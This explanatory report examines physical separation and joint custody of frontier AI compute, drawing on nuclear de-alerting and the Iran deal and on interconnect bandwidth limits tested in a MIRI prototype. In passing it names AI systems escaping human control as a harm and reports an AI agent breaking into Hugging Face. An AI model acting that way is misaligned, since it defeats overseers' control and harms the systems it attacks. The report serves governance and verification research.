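# Physical separation and joint custody of frontier AI compute

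## What makes AI compute ready for misuse

Physical separation and joint custody are two proposed ways to control the hardware that advanced AI runs on. Physical separation means keeping the parts of a computing cluster in different places, or disconnected from one another, so that anyone who wants to use the cluster must first put it back together. Joint custody means that two or more parties, such as rival states or a company and its government, must consent before anyone can use the chips, the keys that unlock them or the sites that house them. Nuclear powers have used versions of both for their warheads, but neither has yet been put into practice for AI.

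Physical separation and joint custody are meant to address the worry that a government or company that already holds AI chips, a place to run them and a trained model can quickly turn them to harmful ends without anyone's permission. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists new bioweapons, large cyberattacks on infrastructure and AI systems that escape human control among the possible harms. The hardware could be misused in two ways. A party might run an existing model at scale to do damage, for example by having thousands of copies probe another country's power grid. Or it might train a model more capable than any it has, after promising not to. Starting to run an existing model may take only hours, while training a stronger one takes weeks or months on tightly linked chips, so a measure that does a lot to prevent one can do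 almost nothing to prevent the other.

### Training and inference

A trained model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The model processes a batch of data, the software computes how each weight should change to improve the output slightly, and the chips combine their results before the next batch begins. This cycle repeats many times. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call training the most compute-intensive part of AI development ("compute" means computing power). Developers then usually adjust the weights in further rounds, known as post-training.

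Inference is running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, so copies handling different requests don't need to exchange anything. A thousand copies in a thousand places therefore do about as much work as a thousand copies in one data center. A training run spread out the same way would, with ordinary methods, spend most of its time waiting for updates to cross the network.

Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, inference and post-training as separate capacities that an authority might need. They note that if dangerous systems already exist, limits on training matter much less and the authority has to focus on restricting inference.

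### The parts of a cluster

Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its pieces are far apart. In practice, builders pack the chips into large data centres because communicating over long distances takes longer.

AI chips, which do the arithmetic, vary widely in power between generations, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The fast memory beside each processor determines the minimum number of chips needed to run a model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 13 H100s, plus a few more to hold intermediate results, which amounts to two ordinary servers. Harm at scale would take many such copies, but each can run independently of the others.

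The interconnect is the set of high-speed links that lets many chips work on one calculation. Training needs these links across the whole cluster, while inference needs them only within the small group of chips that holds a copy of the model. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use this difference to propose a measure in which groups of, for example, 128 chips have fast internal links but external links so slow that they can carry text but not the updates that training requires. Because each group could still run inference, the measure would do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of existing models. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better distributed training methods could undermine rules that cover only large sites, by letting many sites of around 5,000 chips carry out a large training run together.

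Power and cooling take the longest to build. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the average US time from project approval to running chips at about 24 months, and the chips typically arrive at the end of construction. Cutting the grid connection may not shut down a finished site. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, so a plan to disconnect a site also has to deal with the generators.

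The remaining parts are information and people. A cluster needs the model weights, the software that spreads work across the chips and, for training, a large body of data. Unlike chips, all of this is easy to copy. A small team can keep an existing model running on working hardware, but a frontier training run needs an experienced team that can keep finding and fixing faults for weeks.

Operating keys would be a new part, since today an AI chip generally runs for whoever plugs it in. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design in which thousands of small security circuits sit throughout the chip, and each one blocks some essential operation unless it has recently received authorization. A circuit generates a one-time number, the chip's owner passes it to an authorizer, and the authorizer sends back a licence. If the licences stop coming, the chip stops working. This default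 is necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Requiring licences from two authorizers instead of one would create multi-signature control, the cryptographic form of joint custody.

### How large the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings with a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. Operators may use the same site to experiment on models, train them and serve them to customers, so the hardware for both kinds of misuse is often in one place.

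Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest AI data center in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, had about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. About 80% of the time, such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for New Carlisle is a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the order of the top three is far from certain. A site's full capacity is also not necessarily used for a single training run.

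Meta's Prometheus site had the most computing power of any site in Epoch AI's data in late May 2026, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch projects that Colossus 2 will have more than a million from July. The largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The only Chinese site in the data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, though Epoch's coverage is not comprehensive.

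### From decision to use

Readiness is how soon a holder of compute could put it to a given harmful use after deciding to do so. It depends on the use, since the same cluster can be hours away from one and months away from another. Breakout time is a narrower measure of how long it would take a party to an agreement to go from deciding to break it to having the forbidden capability ready to use.

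Suppose a party has agreed to keep its chips in storage, under a lock it cannot open alone. If it decided to cheat, it would have to complete the following steps before it could put the chips to harmful use.

| Step | Running an existing model | Training a stronger model | Can it overlap with other steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring chips to a suitable building | A few servers per copy | Tens or hundreds of thousands of chips | Yes |
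| Restore power and cooling | For the chips in use | For the whole cluster, for months | Yes |
| Obtain the keys or defeat the lock | Needed | Needed | Yes; engineers can work on a few chips while others are in transit |
| Assemble the staff | A modest crew | A practised team | Yes |
| Reconnect the chips | In small groups | Across the whole cluster | Only in stages, as chips arrive |
| Load and test | Weights and serving software | Training code and data; long fault-finding | Mostly after reconnection |
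| Do the run | Harm can begin within hours | Weeks or months | No |
| Post-train, test and deploy | Not needed | Needed | Mostly after the run |

Because the early steps overlap, breakout time is roughly the time needed for the slowest preparation, plus reconnection and testing, plus the run itself. In a hypothetical case, moving the chips takes 20 days, restoring power takes 5, defeating the lock takes 30, and reconnecting and testing take 10 more. Preparation then takes 40 days. An existing model that would have been ready in one day is ready in 41, while a 90-day training run ends on day 130, about 44% later. The same measure therefore lengthens the timetable proportionally far more for an existing model than for a new one.

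If the lock takes 30 days to defeat, moving the warehouse twice as far away, so that the trucks need 25 days instead of 20, adds nothing to the total delay. The party can also shorten several steps before it decides anything, by training staff, cleaning data and stocking up on cables. None of this breaks a rule unless the agreement covers it. A covert stock, meaning AI chips outside the declared and inspected total, avoids most of the delays in the table.

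There are few real figures for any of this, and the nearest are for new construction. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it was running about 100,000 of them by December. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about 4 months for the fastest frontier facility so far and 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site. A party that only had to reconnect its own chips in a finished building would presumably need less time than either.

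### Why a cap on chips is something else

A cap on the number of chips limits how much compute a party owns, while physical separation and joint custody limit how soon, and with whose consent, the party can use it. Two countries might each own a million H100-equivalents, with one running them on a single campus and the other storing them in crates across ten warehouses, under seals that a rival helps to guard. The first country is far readier to misuse its chips, and even if its stock were halved, it could misuse the rest immediately.

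Limits on the stock of chips are more familiar. The moratorium on chip production that Barnett and colleagues outline would limit the stock worldwide. American export controls limit the stock in other countries. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Finke takes a ceiling on the compute used in any one training run as the basic form of an agreement. Such a ceiling restricts use but doesn't change the stock or its readiness. The chips stay assembled and live, and the agreement depends on noticing when somebody exceeds the ceiling.

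Stock and readiness affect each other. If a training run takes 90 million chip-days, a million chips finish it in 90 days and two million, with perfect scaling, in 45. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreed pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, in which both sides freeze their capabilities but compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower who cheats needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years it needs 5.74 months, although the capability gap has not changed. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates of China or anyone else. Still, the assumed growth is not far from the seven-month doubling that Epoch finds for the largest single site, which is a different quantity but the best public comparison. If such growth continues, a limit on readiness without some limit on stock gets weaker every year.

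### Who has proposed these measures, and whether anyone has adopted them

These ideas come from several separate proposals. Sastry and colleagues listed multiparty control and physical limits on networking among many possible uses of compute in governance, but did not prescribe any of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would begin a training run only after all parties had cryptographically approved the workload. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a hypothetical international body that decides which chips must have built-in enforcement hardware. The most elaborate proposal is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing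 Plan A* explains that all chips go to data centres that both sides can audit. New data centres are built where the rival country can disable or destroy them, an arrangement the group calls mutually assured compute destruction.

The proposals are also at very different stages of development. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to data-centre controls, such as limits on the interconnect, but say that controls inside the chip lack even working prototypes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise calls hardware-embedded enforcement largely theoretical, and chips with built-in networking limits do not exist yet.

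No government appears to have adopted physical separation or joint custody for AI as of late November 2026. Legislators have taken up kill switches instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced after an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill was still in committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A member of the House of Lords proposed emergency powers to close British data centres, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported, and California's governor ordered a panel to study the idea, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). These measures would let one government stop systems within its own reach, but they would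 leave the cluster whole and wouldn't require a second party's agreement before anyone turns it on.

There is even less between Washington and Beijing. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary in The Straits Times. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that a channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which they had discussed in September, was not yet working in mid-November. Neither step puts any chips out of their owners' immediate reach.

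## How nuclear states separated weapons and shared control

A nuclear strike needs a warhead, a missile or aircraft to carry it, and a valid order. Nuclear states have slowed preparation for a strike by storing warheads away from the missiles and aircraft. They have also split the keys or codes so that nobody can complete the order alone. Weapons on alert leave very little time to correct a mistake. Blair estimates in *De-alerting Strategic Forces* that after the Cold War, the United States and Russia still kept about a third of their strategic weapons ready to launch within minutes. Their plans allowed for firing during the 12 to 30 minutes that incoming missiles would be in flight.

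De-alerting means taking steps that significantly lengthen the time to launch. In *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Bailey and Barish (1998) apply the word only to weapons that stay in the active force. They call standing down a missile that is about to be scrapped "deactivation", since nobody plans to return it to service.

### The stand-downs of 1991

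Large-scale de-alerting has happened once, in the autumn of 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union announced it within eight days of each other. On 27 September, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush used his *Address to the Nation on Reducing United States and Soviet Nuclear Weapons* (1991) to order all American strategic bombers to stand down from alert. He gave the same order for the long-range missiles already scheduled for deactivation under START, the arms-reduction treaty he had signed in July. He also withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from ships and attack submarines. The military would destroy many of these and store the rest centrally, available for a future crisis. The first orders covered 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991).

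The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered on 5 October. When the two presidents met in Madrid later that month, Gorbachev (1991) reported that all heavy bombers and 503 missiles carrying 1,154 warheads were coming off alert, and that the bombers' weapons went into depots.

Both governments took these steps quickly because they did not wait for a treaty and gave up little. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991) judged that the Soviet measures would have minimal impact on strategic capabilities. Of the 503 Soviet missiles, 326 were ageing SS-11s, and Moscow said 126 of those were already off alert. The 450 American Minuteman IIs were also due for destruction, so Bailey and Barish count them as deactivated rather than de-alerted. Only the bombers and the stored naval weapons were de-alerted in the strict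 sense. Both countries kept armed submarines and their newer missiles.

In a 2012 study, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists two decades of further reductions in readiness. The time needed to ready NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft rose from minutes to weeks in 1995, and to months in 2002. The bombs stayed in vaults a few metres below the aircraft, so the longer delay came from training, staffing and procedures rather than distance. Some measures did almost nothing. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to aim their missiles at the open ocean, and US Strategic Command accepted this because crews could restore the real targets within minutes.

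### Strategic escrow

In 1997 Stansfield Turner, a retired admiral and former director of the CIA, proposed extending the 1991 method to long-range weapons. Under his plan, which he called "strategic escrow" in *A US Initiative to Cage the Nuclear Genie*, the United States would take about 1,000 warheads off their launchers, store them some distance away and invite Russian observers to each storage site. The observers would count the warheads as they arrived, record any that were moved and hold surprise inventories. They could also check that no other warheads had been put on the empty launchers.

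Turner (2001), in *The Dilemma of Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, proposed storing warheads at least 300 miles from their launchers, and stated explicitly that Russian observers would have no control over them. The United States could take the warheads back if it wanted to, so strategic escrow is observed physical separation rather than joint custody. The observers would see preparations begin days or weeks before they were complete, and Turner expected governments to use that time for diplomacy.

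Turner considered the first step safe because the United States had far more warheads than it could use. In early 1997, each side had about 8,000 ready warheads. If Russia didn't reciprocate, the United States would still own as many warheads as before. If Russia did, further rounds would bring both sides down to about 1,000 ready warheads within a few years. Reductions beyond that would require negotiation, since hidden weapons matter more as the ready force shrinks, and would have to include the other nuclear powers. Turner ultimately wanted every warhead in the world in internationally supervised storage. No government adopted the plan.

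Blair set out a wider range of options. Crews could flip safety switches inside the Minuteman silos and send submarines on patrol without certain electronic parts needed to launch their missiles. They could also store each warhead in an empty silo or launch tube next to its missile, or move all warheads to depots on land.

| Measure | Status | Time to restore readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Aim missiles at the open ocean | Adopted, 1994 | Minutes |
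| Safety switches in silos, parts left off submarines | Proposed by Blair | About 24 hours for most of the force |
| Warheads in silos or tubes beside their missiles | Proposed by Blair | Days to weeks |
| Warheads at least 300 miles from launchers, under observation | Proposed by Turner | Days or weeks |
| All warheads in land depots | Proposed by Blair | Weeks to months |
| B-1B bomber removed from nuclear duty | Adopted, 1997 | Up to six months |

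An owner can reverse every measure in the table without anyone else's permission.

### Two keys and coded locks

Between 1958 and 1963, the United States stationed 60 Thor medium-range missiles at British air bases. Britain's Royal Air Force owned and operated the missiles, while the United States kept ownership of the warheads. The two governments agreed in 1958 that any launch would be a joint decision, and the equipment required two keys to enforce this. A British officer's key controlled the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could refuse by having its officer not turn the key.

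This arrangement was full joint custody, but between allies who each wanted the other to be able to fire in a war. The keys mostly settled who would decide to fire. Their effectiveness also depended on the people guarding them, because the missiles, the warheads and both officers were on the same base.

That weakness led to the permissive action link, a coded lock inside the weapon. In 1960, members of a congressional committee visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying American bombs with very few American guards nearby. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. The lock blocks the arming process until someone enters the right code, which comes from the American chain of command. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. An ally, a thief or a rebellious officer could hold a complete bomb without being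 able to set it off. A state that kept one for long enough could take it apart and reuse the nuclear material, so the lock gives the weapon's owner time to recover it.

Permissive action links usually protect a government against its own forces and its allies, and give no rival a veto. The same is true of the rules for issuing a launch order. Bailey and Barish describe American launch codes kept in a safe that two people must open together, each holding part of the key or combination; in Russia it takes three people. Blair doubts that the two-person rule is still enough, since a cyberattack might bypass both people at once. Multi-signature control of AI chips would give a competitor one of the codes, which no nuclear state has tried.

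### Dangerous plants and stored centrifuges

Control over materials starts before there is a weapon to store or lock. The first detailed plan was the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the US State Department published in March 1946. Dean Acheson chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal led the consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They argued that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic industries, because plants that supply power stations can also supply a bomb programme. They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants.

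The authority would also spread those plants among nations. This was meant to make a seizure visible and limit the seizing country's head start, not to prevent the seizure. If a government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have an unmistakable warning. The government would still need time to turn the plants' output into bombs, and the other countries would have similar plants within their borders.

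Bernard Baruch took a modified version to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while every other country gave up the means to build any. Nobody built a plant under the scheme, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

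The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to lengthen its breakout time from two to three months to at least a year. Breakout time meant the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon, excluding the work of building it. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope U-235, to 3 to 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed. It agreed to keep 6,104 in place, to use only 5,060 of those, all older IR-1 machines, for enriching uranium, and to store the rest of the 19,000 at its Natanz site, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored them. It also agreed to hold no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, enriched to at most 3.67%.

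A rough calculation shows where the year came from. The IAEA's benchmark for one weapon is 25 kilograms of U-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium at 90%. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% U-235 in the waste, each kilogram at 90% takes about 193 units, which makes about 5,400 in all. The permitted stock of low-enriched uranium has already absorbed some of that effort, and using it reduces the total to about 4,400. If an IR-1 delivers 0.9 units a year, 5,060 of them deliver about 4,550:

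4,400 ÷ 4,550 ≈ 0.97 years, or between 11 and 12 months.

With 19,000 such centrifuges, the same job takes about three months. The one-year timeline therefore depended on how long Iran would need to reinstall the stored centrifuges, and on inspectors seeing that work begin. It depended just as much on the limit on enriched uranium, because a larger stock would have left Iran with less enrichment to do.

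The United States withdrew in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then exceeded its stockpile limit in July 2019. It then installed more advanced centrifuges, and began enriching to 60% in April 2021. Reaching 60% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. By June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

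Storage and monitoring worked as the negotiators intended while the agreement held. But Iran had kept the machines on its own soil, along with its engineers' knowledge, so the year of delay was lost once the political bargain failed.

### The race to restore weapons

The main objection to de-alerting is that both sides may race to rearm in a crisis. Suppose two rivals have put all their warheads in storage. One can make its first ten ready to launch in three days, while the other needs six days and keeps its warheads in five depots. If both started at once, the faster side would then have three days in which it could destroy the slower side's depots without fear of a nuclear reply. The slower side knows this, so it has a reason to start early, perhaps on a rumour. The faster side sees the trucks move and starts too. Even if both only want to protect themselves, each appears to the other to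 be preparing an attack.

Bailey and Barish add that governments would train for this race in peacetime and might cut corners on safety to win it. A government that didn't train would be unable to restore its forces in time, and one that feared provoking its rival might hesitate and invite the attack it was trying to avoid. They argue that observers would be little help, because a government under threat would probably treat them as enemy agents and restrict their access. The Pentagon rejected de-alerting on similar grounds in 1999. Britain had refused in 1998 to store its submarines' warheads ashore, and the Obama administration's 2010 review left the US alert posture unchanged.

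UNIDIR calls the re-alerting race a "straw man", partly because today's forces would race too. In a crisis, bombers would load weapons, submarines would leave port and mobile missiles would disperse into forests, all in view of the other side's satellites. Blair makes the same point. This is fair criticism of anyone who treats the present posture as calm, but it doesn't show that a race from storage would be safer.

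UNIDIR's other argument is that striking first would be irrational, because the attacker could never be sure of destroying enough to escape retaliation. For the United States, this argument depends mainly on armed submarines at sea, so it works well for partial de-alerting but much less well for Turner's end point, where the submarines' warheads would also be in storage. UNIDIR also says the Livermore critique appears to assume that only the United States would de-alert. That is only partly right, because Bailey and Barish also consider an aggressor that joins the arrangement and cheats, with hidden weapons or a faster way to restore its own.

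Blair replies with a design for a reserve force that would spread Minuteman warheads over 225 silos, each next to a silo with an unarmed missile, and put others in separate tubes on 11 submarines. An attacker with a few hidden weapons could destroy five depots but would do little damage to a force spread across hundreds of places. Blair accepts that depots are dangerous without strict conditions. Monitors would have to account for every warhead, all five recognised nuclear powers would have to take part, and the depots would have to survive a small nuclear attack. He also wants an agreed procedure for returning to alert, so that one side's precaution doesn't surprise the other, and possibly limits on conventional forces that could attack the depots.

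Governments have also feared the race less in practice than in their stated arguments. UNIDIR reports that General Colin Powell, then the top US military officer, warned that reloading naval nuclear weapons during a crisis could send an exaggerated signal. Two years later he carried out their removal. No dangerous race followed, but in 1991 US-Soviet relations were improving and thousands of other weapons stayed ready. No two rivals have entered a serious crisis with all their warheads in storage. The objection is therefore strongest against storing all warheads at a few sites, and weak against reductions that leave each side a force the other can't destroy.

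### What carries over to AI

AI chips resemble warheads and centrifuges in the ways that matter for storage: inspectors can count them, and their owner can't use them while they sit unpowered in a warehouse. The nuclear cases also suggest what to measure, since distance had little effect on NATO's readiness, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium mattered as well as its centrifuges. For compute, the equivalent of that stock is a trained model, because training, like enrichment, is work done in advance.

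The comparison with AI is limited because model weights, unlike warheads, can be copied. A government that has put a warhead in storage and wants another must find more nuclear material and build it. It might have hidden other warheads beforehand, and Bailey and Barish think inspectors could never rule that out, but each of those still had to come from a weapons plant. A company could hand over a model's weights and keep a perfect copy on a few disks. Escrow for AI would therefore have to hold the chips, and undeclared chips would be its weak point. The nuclear record on undeclared sites is mixed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that an early inspection system built around declared facilities repeatedly missed secret ones, although the programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon.

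A warhead also has no daily commercial use, so its owner loses no income by storing it. Bailey and Barish say that the US military saved a significant amount of money on training and security when it took nuclear weapons off ships. AI chips earn money only while they run, and they lose value as better ones come out. Turner could begin with 1,000 warheads that the United States didn't need, but no leading AI company has a comparable surplus of chips. Locks that leave the hardware in place would cost less, since the chips could keep working until someone withheld consent. But the chips would stay assembled and powered, so anyone who defeated the lock could use them at once.

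Submarines made partial de-alerting tolerable because a few armed ones can deter an attack no matter how many warheads the enemy restores. AI compute has no obvious counterpart, which matters if rivals ever race to reconnect their chips. A small reserve of running chips doesn't offer the same security against a rival that restores a much larger cluster, because the amount of computing power still affects who is ahead in AI.

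## The case for taking clusters apart

Governments could start taking clusters apart with the tools they already have, since unplugging a cable needs no research, while controls built into the chips are still years away. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that controls able to resist a state that cheats in secret will need another two to five years of development, and then more time to reach the chips in use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has done much of the work on measures such as taking clusters apart. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

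Physical measures also reveal little. An inspector can see that a socket is empty without seeing the model's weights, training data or code, the things a rival would most like to steal.

The main benefit of taking clusters apart comes when an agreement breaks down. A party that has promised not to train a stronger model, but still has a complete cluster, can start training on the day it changes its mind. If it first has to reconnect tens of thousands of chips, the work takes time, and cameras can record it. Other governments then have time to object, threaten or prepare before training begins.

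Destroying the hardware would cause a much longer delay than taking clusters apart. Scher and colleagues say that if countries decommissioned their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. But that would also end every harmless use of the chips and leave a government that feared betrayal without hardware to fall back on. Taking a cluster apart is easier to agree to because its owner can put it back together if the deal collapses. Scher and Thiergart count this reversibility as both an advantage and a weakness of limits on the interconnect. It is a weakness because a change of government can end an agreement as abruptly as the United States left the Iran deal.

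### Removing the fast cables

The most common way to train a model across many machines is to give each group of chips a copy of the model and its own share of the data. After each batch, the groups exchange updates that contain roughly one number per weight, so each update is about as large as the model.

Scher and Thiergart calculate how much bandwidth groups of 128 H100s need for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. During training, each group has to send and receive about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. If the same group only answers text requests, it needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second, around 1.5 million times less.

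The simplest way to exploit this difference is to remove the fast cables between server racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts their speed at about 400 gigabytes a second and suggests replacing them with ordinary copper links that carry about 100 megabytes a second. The table gives the time needed to exchange 2 terabytes of updates at those two speeds and at 100 kilobytes a second. The last column assumes a training method that exchanges a thousandth as much data.

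| Link speed | 2 terabytes | 2 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabytes a second | 5 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours | 20 seconds |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 5.6 hours |

Suppose the chips calculate for 10 seconds between exchanges. With the fast cables, one round of calculation and exchange takes 15 seconds. With the copper links, it takes more than five and a half hours, so a 90-day training run would take about 330 years. If the developer can cut the traffic a thousandfold, a round takes 30 seconds and the run takes 180 days. This assumes that the model still learns as much in each round. It may learn less, in which case the run would take longer.

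So the delay depends heavily on the training method. Researchers already have commercial reasons to reduce traffic, such as wanting to train across several sites. Scher and Thiergart offer a rough guess that published techniques could together cut traffic about 10,000-fold. With that reduction, the exchange over copper links would take two seconds. Removing the cables would then add almost nothing to the length of a run, apart from the time the owner spends adapting its software.

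Removing the cables between racks also leaves each rack intact. A current Nvidia rack's internal links use more than 5,000 cables and carry 130 terabytes a second, according to NVIDIA's *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*. The rack has the computing power of roughly 100 H100s, which is plenty to run a large model and enough for modest training. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one rack could perform 10^24 operations in about four months, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A run a hundred times larger would take 32 years. Cable removal therefore hinders frontier training but does little to limit small models.

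Nobody appears to have timed the reconnection of a large cluster, so any estimate of how long it would take is a guess. At a hypothetical site with 200,000 cables between its racks, 200 technicians who each need five minutes per cable would take 83 hours, or about ten working days, to reconnect them all. They would then have to find and fix any faults. Twice as many technicians would need half as long for the reconnection. Taking the cables away may matter more than unplugging them, because the owner would also have to find 200,000 new ones, and an order of that size is hard to keep secret.

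### Capping the bandwidth

Slower links restore the margin. In the table, limiting the link to 100 kilobytes a second brings the exchange back to 5.6 hours even after a thousandfold cut in traffic. Ordinary network equipment is much faster than that, so enforcing the limit requires a device on the cable that inspectors can examine.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes limiting each rack to 100 kilobytes a second, based on what inference needs. In late 2025 Google had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s, and each month it processed 480 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. That comes to about 6,000 tokens a second for a rack of 100 H100s, or around 20 kilobytes a second, so the limit leaves some room for busy periods, but not a lot.

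Scher and Thiergart reach nearly the same number by starting from what training needs. Ordinary training needs 131 gigabytes a second, and they assume that the developer has already achieved the 10,000-fold cut, which leaves 13.1 megabytes a second. They set the limit at about a hundredth of this, 125 kilobytes a second for each group of 128 chips, so that a prohibited run would take about 100 times as long. A 90-day run would take almost 25 years. Text inference needs 85 kilobytes a second, so it just fits within the limit.

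A lower speed limit would interfere with ordinary customers, and another hundredfold improvement in training methods would bring training traffic down to the current limit. Scher and Thiergart think training will probably always need more communication than inference, but they expect the permitted speed would have to change over time. They also note that some other ways of dividing a training run start from a smaller gap, at least a thousandfold instead of 1.5 million-fold.

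A permanent limit would make the chips nearly useless, because loading the Llama model through it would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch with slow and fast settings, which operators could turn to fast at agreed times, perhaps once every 48 hours. Cameras and visiting inspectors would check its position. They expect suitable equipment to take less than two years to develop. The equipment would probably be cheap relative to the site. The nearest estimate is for a more complicated device, an optical tap that copies the traffic inside a data centre for inspectors to analyse. nacicankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, puts the upfront cost of such taps at 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre's cost.

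The switch is also the easiest of these measures to reverse. If the fast cables are still in place behind it, an owner that no longer cares about being caught can restore full speed almost at once. Other governments would get an alarm but hardly any time to act on it. An agreement meant to provide both an alarm and time to act would have to remove most of the fast cables and put the limiting devices on the slow links that remain.

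### The MIRI prototype

In July 2026 a small project supervised by MIRI's governance team tested interconnect limits on real hardware. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, an older model than the H100. An ordinary 100-gigabit-per-second Ethernet link connected the servers.

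A small program on each server read the network counters and sent the results to a central database, and a separate tool raised an alert if traffic stayed above a limit. In practice, an outside auditor would supply this software and the AI developer would install it. The two would first agree on the limit, by default between 1 and 10 megabits a second. The developer would also have to vouch that the program covered every link between servers and that nobody had altered its reports.

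For the prohibited activity, Sarbakysh and Moskvin further trained two existing language models, with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights. For the permitted activity, they had a 70-billion-weight model answer text requests and two other models generate images and five-second videos. This was partly to check Scher and Thiergart's concern that images and video might need too much bandwidth to fit under a limit meant for text.

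The training runs sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, at least 100,000 times less. Image generation came closest to the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with bursts of about 700 kilobytes when a request arrived every two seconds. Video generation needed less than image generation because the chips spend so long on each clip that they rarely send data. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for that.

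They also tried a published training method designed for slow connections. It reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the data still crossed in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which triggered the alert.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second, as opposed to an alert, would stop prohibited runs from finishing in a reasonable time, but they present only traffic measurements and no timings for a capped run. Going by their totals, the ordinary run's 10 terabytes would take roughly 116 days to cross the link at that speed, and the low-communication run's 100 gigabytes would take roughly 28 hours. For a model this small, the limit would make ordinary training impractical but would only slow low-communication training.

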